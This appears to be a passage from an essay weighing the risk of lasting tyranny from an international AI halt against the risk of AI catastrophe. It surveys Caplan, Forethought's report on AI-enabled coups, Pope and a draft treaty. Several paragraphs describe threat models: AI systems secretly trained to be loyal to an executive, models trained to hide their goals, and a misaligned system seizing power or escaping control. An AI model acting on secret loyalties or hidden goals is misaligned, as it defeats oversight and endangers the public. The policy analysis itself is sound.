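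A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its leaders would have no free country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, perhaps in response to a threat that seemed too big for separate countries, but feared it might then become totalitarian. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He raised this to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. He admitted that all of this involved guesswork.

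On these figures, world government is the main danger. If trying to halt AI made a single world state 10 percentage points more likely, it would add about 2.5 points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. A treaty that left every country independent would add almost nothing to that risk.

Caplan worried much less about surveillance than about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He thought surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but probably would not make the regime last longer, because the real threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. If he was right, mass surveillance could make people's lives miserable without making their oppression permanent.

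He also suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view of an enforced dystopia from which humanity can never recover, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. The comparison depends heavily on how long the tyranny lasts. Huemer (2020) supposed that humanity survives for another million years with a population of 8 billion and an average life of 80 years, which gives 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. On the same assumptions, a tyranny of 1,000 years would take up a thousandth of the future, so even if life under it were worth nothing, it would be only about a thousandth as bad as extinction. A permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction if life under it were worth nothing, and worse if people would be better off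 dead. Caplan's 5 per cent estimate covers all of these cases.

Someone who counts only people alive today would probably think extinction worse than totalitarianism. Extinction would kill everyone, whereas three-quarters of Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, which Caplan says had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime.

Caplan conceded that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action. But he thought people often exaggerate such dangers, and pointed out that totalitarian rulers tend to miss real ones because their subordinates are afraid to bring bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A tyranny that arose from an effort to prevent an AI catastrophe might therefore miss signs that one was coming.

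There is little research on the subject. A participant in the online discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* listed Caplan's essay and a few other pieces and called the collection "pretty lame".

### How a halt could lead to tyranny

A specialist in AI hardware who had helped advise the American government on chip export controls argued in an online essay that draconian measures against AI could cause an irrevocable catastrophe of their own. The controls would have to be severe, and so much else depends on compute that whoever controlled the world's supply would hold great power. A politician could use that power to stay in office permanently. The specialist thought this especially dangerous while democracies were weakening, and judged that the measures probably carried more risk than they removed.

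The essay also disputed the comparison between chips and uranium. A government doesn't have to watch everyone who turns on a light to make sure that uranium is used only to generate electricity. AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, so the specialist thought severe controls would intrude on nearly everyone who uses them. After months of looking for a technical way to stop only the most dangerous uses and preserve everyone else's privacy, the specialist concluded there probably was none.

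This objection is strong against policing what people do with AI, but weaker against a halt that forbids only large training runs, at least until finished models can do AI research. The specialist thought some export rules and identity checks on chip buyers were justified.

Control of compute could also give a government political power even if it never read anyone's messages. Officials who can switch off a data centre for breaking the rules can threaten a newspaper or an opposition party that depends on it. PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed a global regime that could overrule individual countries and decide when developers may train any model with more than a billion parameters. That threshold is below the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. PauseAI conceded that centralising AI might create "a single point of failure".

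The 2025 draft treaty would concentrate authority too. Scher and colleagues propose that an executive council govern it, with the United States and China as the first members. They want few parties involved in changing the rules, so that the council can respond quickly to developments. This is sensible if AI advances suddenly, but it leaves most countries dependent on two governments, one of them already authoritarian. The risk of tyranny would grow with time if Matthew Barnett is right that only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades.

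### How racing could lead to tyranny

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. But they think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world, and others might be unable to remove them.

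They do not say how they arrived at that number. They also think the developers are unlikely to keep control of superintelligence, although their argument depends on it. If superintelligence escapes control and kills everyone, there will be no human tyranny. People who think that outcome likely should therefore put less weight on the risk of tyranny by developers who keep control.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, explains how a few people could use advanced AI to seize a country. Every dictator has needed soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse to cooperate, but advanced AI could replace them all. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him even if his orders are illegal.

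A coup could also begin inside an AI company. A chief executive who had replaced most engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually an army would buy them. Or a few executives or officials might keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into other people's weapons. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop the rest from intervening.

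These scenarios require far more capable AI than existed when Davidson and colleagues published their report in April 2025. Researchers had already trained models to hide their true goals, but Forethought called this deception basic and easy to discover. An auditor whose AI was weaker than the company's might find a more sophisticated secret loyalty much harder to detect.

AI could also solve the problem of succession, which Caplan thought had ended totalitarian rule. A ruler who could leave loyal AI systems in charge would not need to find a loyal successor. Bostrom had suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the others. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop the first country from keeping its monopoly for long enough. But Forethought argues that once AI can do AI research, a small lead might quickly become a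 huge one, which is a reason to doubt Caplan's answer.

A coup might not leave its human leader in charge, either. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with power and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. This would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power itself.

AI makes ordinary repression cheaper as well. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch some 16 million people. Suppose each person speaks and writes 20,000 words a day, and an AI model can read a million words for 20 cents. Reading one person's words would then cost about $1.50 a year, or roughly $500 million for a country the size of the United States, not including the cost of collecting them. A halt would do little to prevent this, because the draft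 treaty lets people keep using existing models, which are already good enough to search conversations for forbidden opinions.

### Does AI centralise power anyway?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who took part in the same 2023 debate as Barnett, argued that AI favours concentrated power even without a halt. The most capable models are expensive, so rich organisations build them. Pope also thought AI systems were easier to control than people. A developer can test thousands of prompts on a model without the model detecting it, choose everything it learns from and alter its internal workings, and the model has no legal right to resist. He therefore expected governments, companies and wealthy individuals to be able to turn money directly into loyal intelligence. *All Watched Over* (2026) also raises the concern that, as AI needs ever larger data centres, the concentration of power could be the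 "default path".

However, running a model costs far less than training it, so once a model has learned a skill, its owner can cheaply offer that skill to millions of people, though the owner can also refuse to.

Pope thought a pause that bound all the leading companies equally would very likely reduce centralisation, because others could catch up, whereas a pause that bound only half of them would probably increase it. He was most worried by rules that would reserve the best AI for a privileged group for a long time, not by regulation in general. On this view, exemptions from a halt could do more harm than its strictness. If armies kept developing AI while companies stopped, the halt could create the concentration of power that its supporters fear.

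A halt also only postpones the danger of an AI-enabled coup, since somebody may still build superintelligence after the halt ends. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will use the time to set up institutions that can control superintelligence. If democratic institutions weakened during the halt, the delay could make tyranny more likely.

### Comparing the risks

Let T be the probability of lasting tyranny and C the probability of another catastrophe, such as extinction. A subscript 1 means that governments attempt a halt, and 0 means that they do not. Let t and c stand for how bad each outcome would be. If the two outcomes cannot both happen, and everything else is equal, the expected harm is

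with a halt: T₁t + C₁c

without a halt: T₀t + C₀c

The halt is therefore the better choice if

(C₀ − C₁)c > (T₁ − T₀)t

In words, the reduction in the risk of catastrophe has to outweigh any increase in the risk of tyranny. If a halt reduces both risks, it is better whatever the weights. The following numbers are invented, and both people count each outcome as 100 units of harm:

| | Supporter of a halt | Opponent of a halt |
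|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without a halt (C₀) | 20% | 3% |
| Catastrophe with a halt (C₁) | 8% | 2% |
| Lasting tyranny without a halt (T₀) | 10% | 4% |
| Lasting tyranny with a halt (T₁) | 5% | 12% |
| Expected harm without a halt | 30 | 7 |
| Expected harm with a halt | 13 | 14 |

The supporter and the opponent of a halt are both reasoning correctly from their own estimates. The supporter thinks a halt makes tyranny and extinction less likely, so she would favour it even if tyranny were far worse than extinction. The opponent would change his mind only if he thought tyranny was less than an eighth as bad as extinction.

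Someone who agrees with the supporter about catastrophe and with the opponent about tyranny would narrowly favour a halt, because her expected harm is 24 without one and 20 with one. If she thought tyranny twice as bad as extinction, the figures would be 28 and 32, and she would oppose a halt. Her position therefore depends on how bad she thinks tyranny is compared with extinction, and Caplan is unsure which is worse.

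The probabilities are not independent. Anyone who thinks, like Pope, that developers can easily control AI should expect fewer accidents but also more obedient robot armies, and so can reasonably lower C₀ but may have to raise T₀.

Nora Belrose's estimate of a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny cannot be used as T₁, because it applied only to a global pause that succeeded, and T₁ has to include attempts that fail. If one attempt in five succeeded, with a 35 per cent chance of tyranny, and failure left the risk at 4 per cent, T₁ would be about 10 per cent. But an attempt would then have only a one in five chance of doing much to prevent a catastrophe.

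Some supporters of restraint use much higher numbers than those in the table. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, gives the plan a roughly 15 per cent chance of ending in total catastrophe and thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. If losing control means catastrophe, the plan lowers that risk by at least 35 percentage points. If catastrophe and tyranny are counted as equally bad, the plan would then be worth adopting even if it raised the risk of tyranny by nearly as much. Kokotajlo gives anything like it only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

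### Would safeguards hold?

T₁ depends partly on how well people could limit the powers that a halt created. Scher and colleagues suggest defining those powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and making the system's work transparent.

Some evidence suggests that narrow mandates can last. For more than half a century, international nuclear inspectors have kept to places connected with the nuclear industry, gaining wider access only in countries that agreed to it. National agencies have a worse record. For example, telephone records gathered for American drug investigations were used in unrelated cases. Pope recommended that any AI regulator make decisions only on specific safety grounds, using objective measurements where possible, so that politicians would gain little by capturing it.

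Plan A relies more on shared control. According to 80,000 Hours, it would have no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. Besides holding kill switches, the United States and China could each build new data centres where the other could destroy them without bloodshed. The United States could build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. These arrangements would make it hard for either government to dominate the other, but they would do less to protect citizens from their own government, because China is unlikely to disable American computers just to stop the US government from spying on Americans.

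Forethought's proposals deal more directly with a government that turns on its own people. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and nobody could command enough of it to stage a coup. Companies would train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors would check the models for secret loyalties. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power.

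An expiry date would make governments decide openly whether to continue a halt. The MIRI draft has none, and instead suggests lifting the restrictions when researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work, and when governments have strong controls on misuse. Somebody has to judge whether these conditions are met, and Pope warned that a powerful regulator would have an enormous incentive never to recognise a solution to alignment, since it would then lose its purpose. A fixed date avoids this problem but might end the halt while the danger remained. Governments can also abolish the date, as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995 when they made the treaty permanent after its initial 25-year term.

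From 2006, a secret court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records after hearing only the government's side. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the details. In May 2015 an ordinary federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. The provision the agency relied on expired a few weeks later, which forced Congress to vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Judicial review and the expiry date both worked as safeguards, but only after a leak had made the programme public. If a halt's inspectors had to publish what they collected and from whom, courts and legislators could act much sooner.

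Some limits have held because powerful people chose to respect them. Forethought points out that George Washington and most later presidents declined to seek a third term. It also notes that the American Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, even though a simple majority could abolish it. But Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, and senators have since exempted nominations from the filibuster.

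Other limits depend on subordinates who refuse orders. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than comply. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped force Nixon to resign the following year. Human inspectors and police enforcing an AI halt could also refuse orders or leak information. If governments replaced them with AI systems that always obeyed, the halt would lose one of its best protections against abuse.
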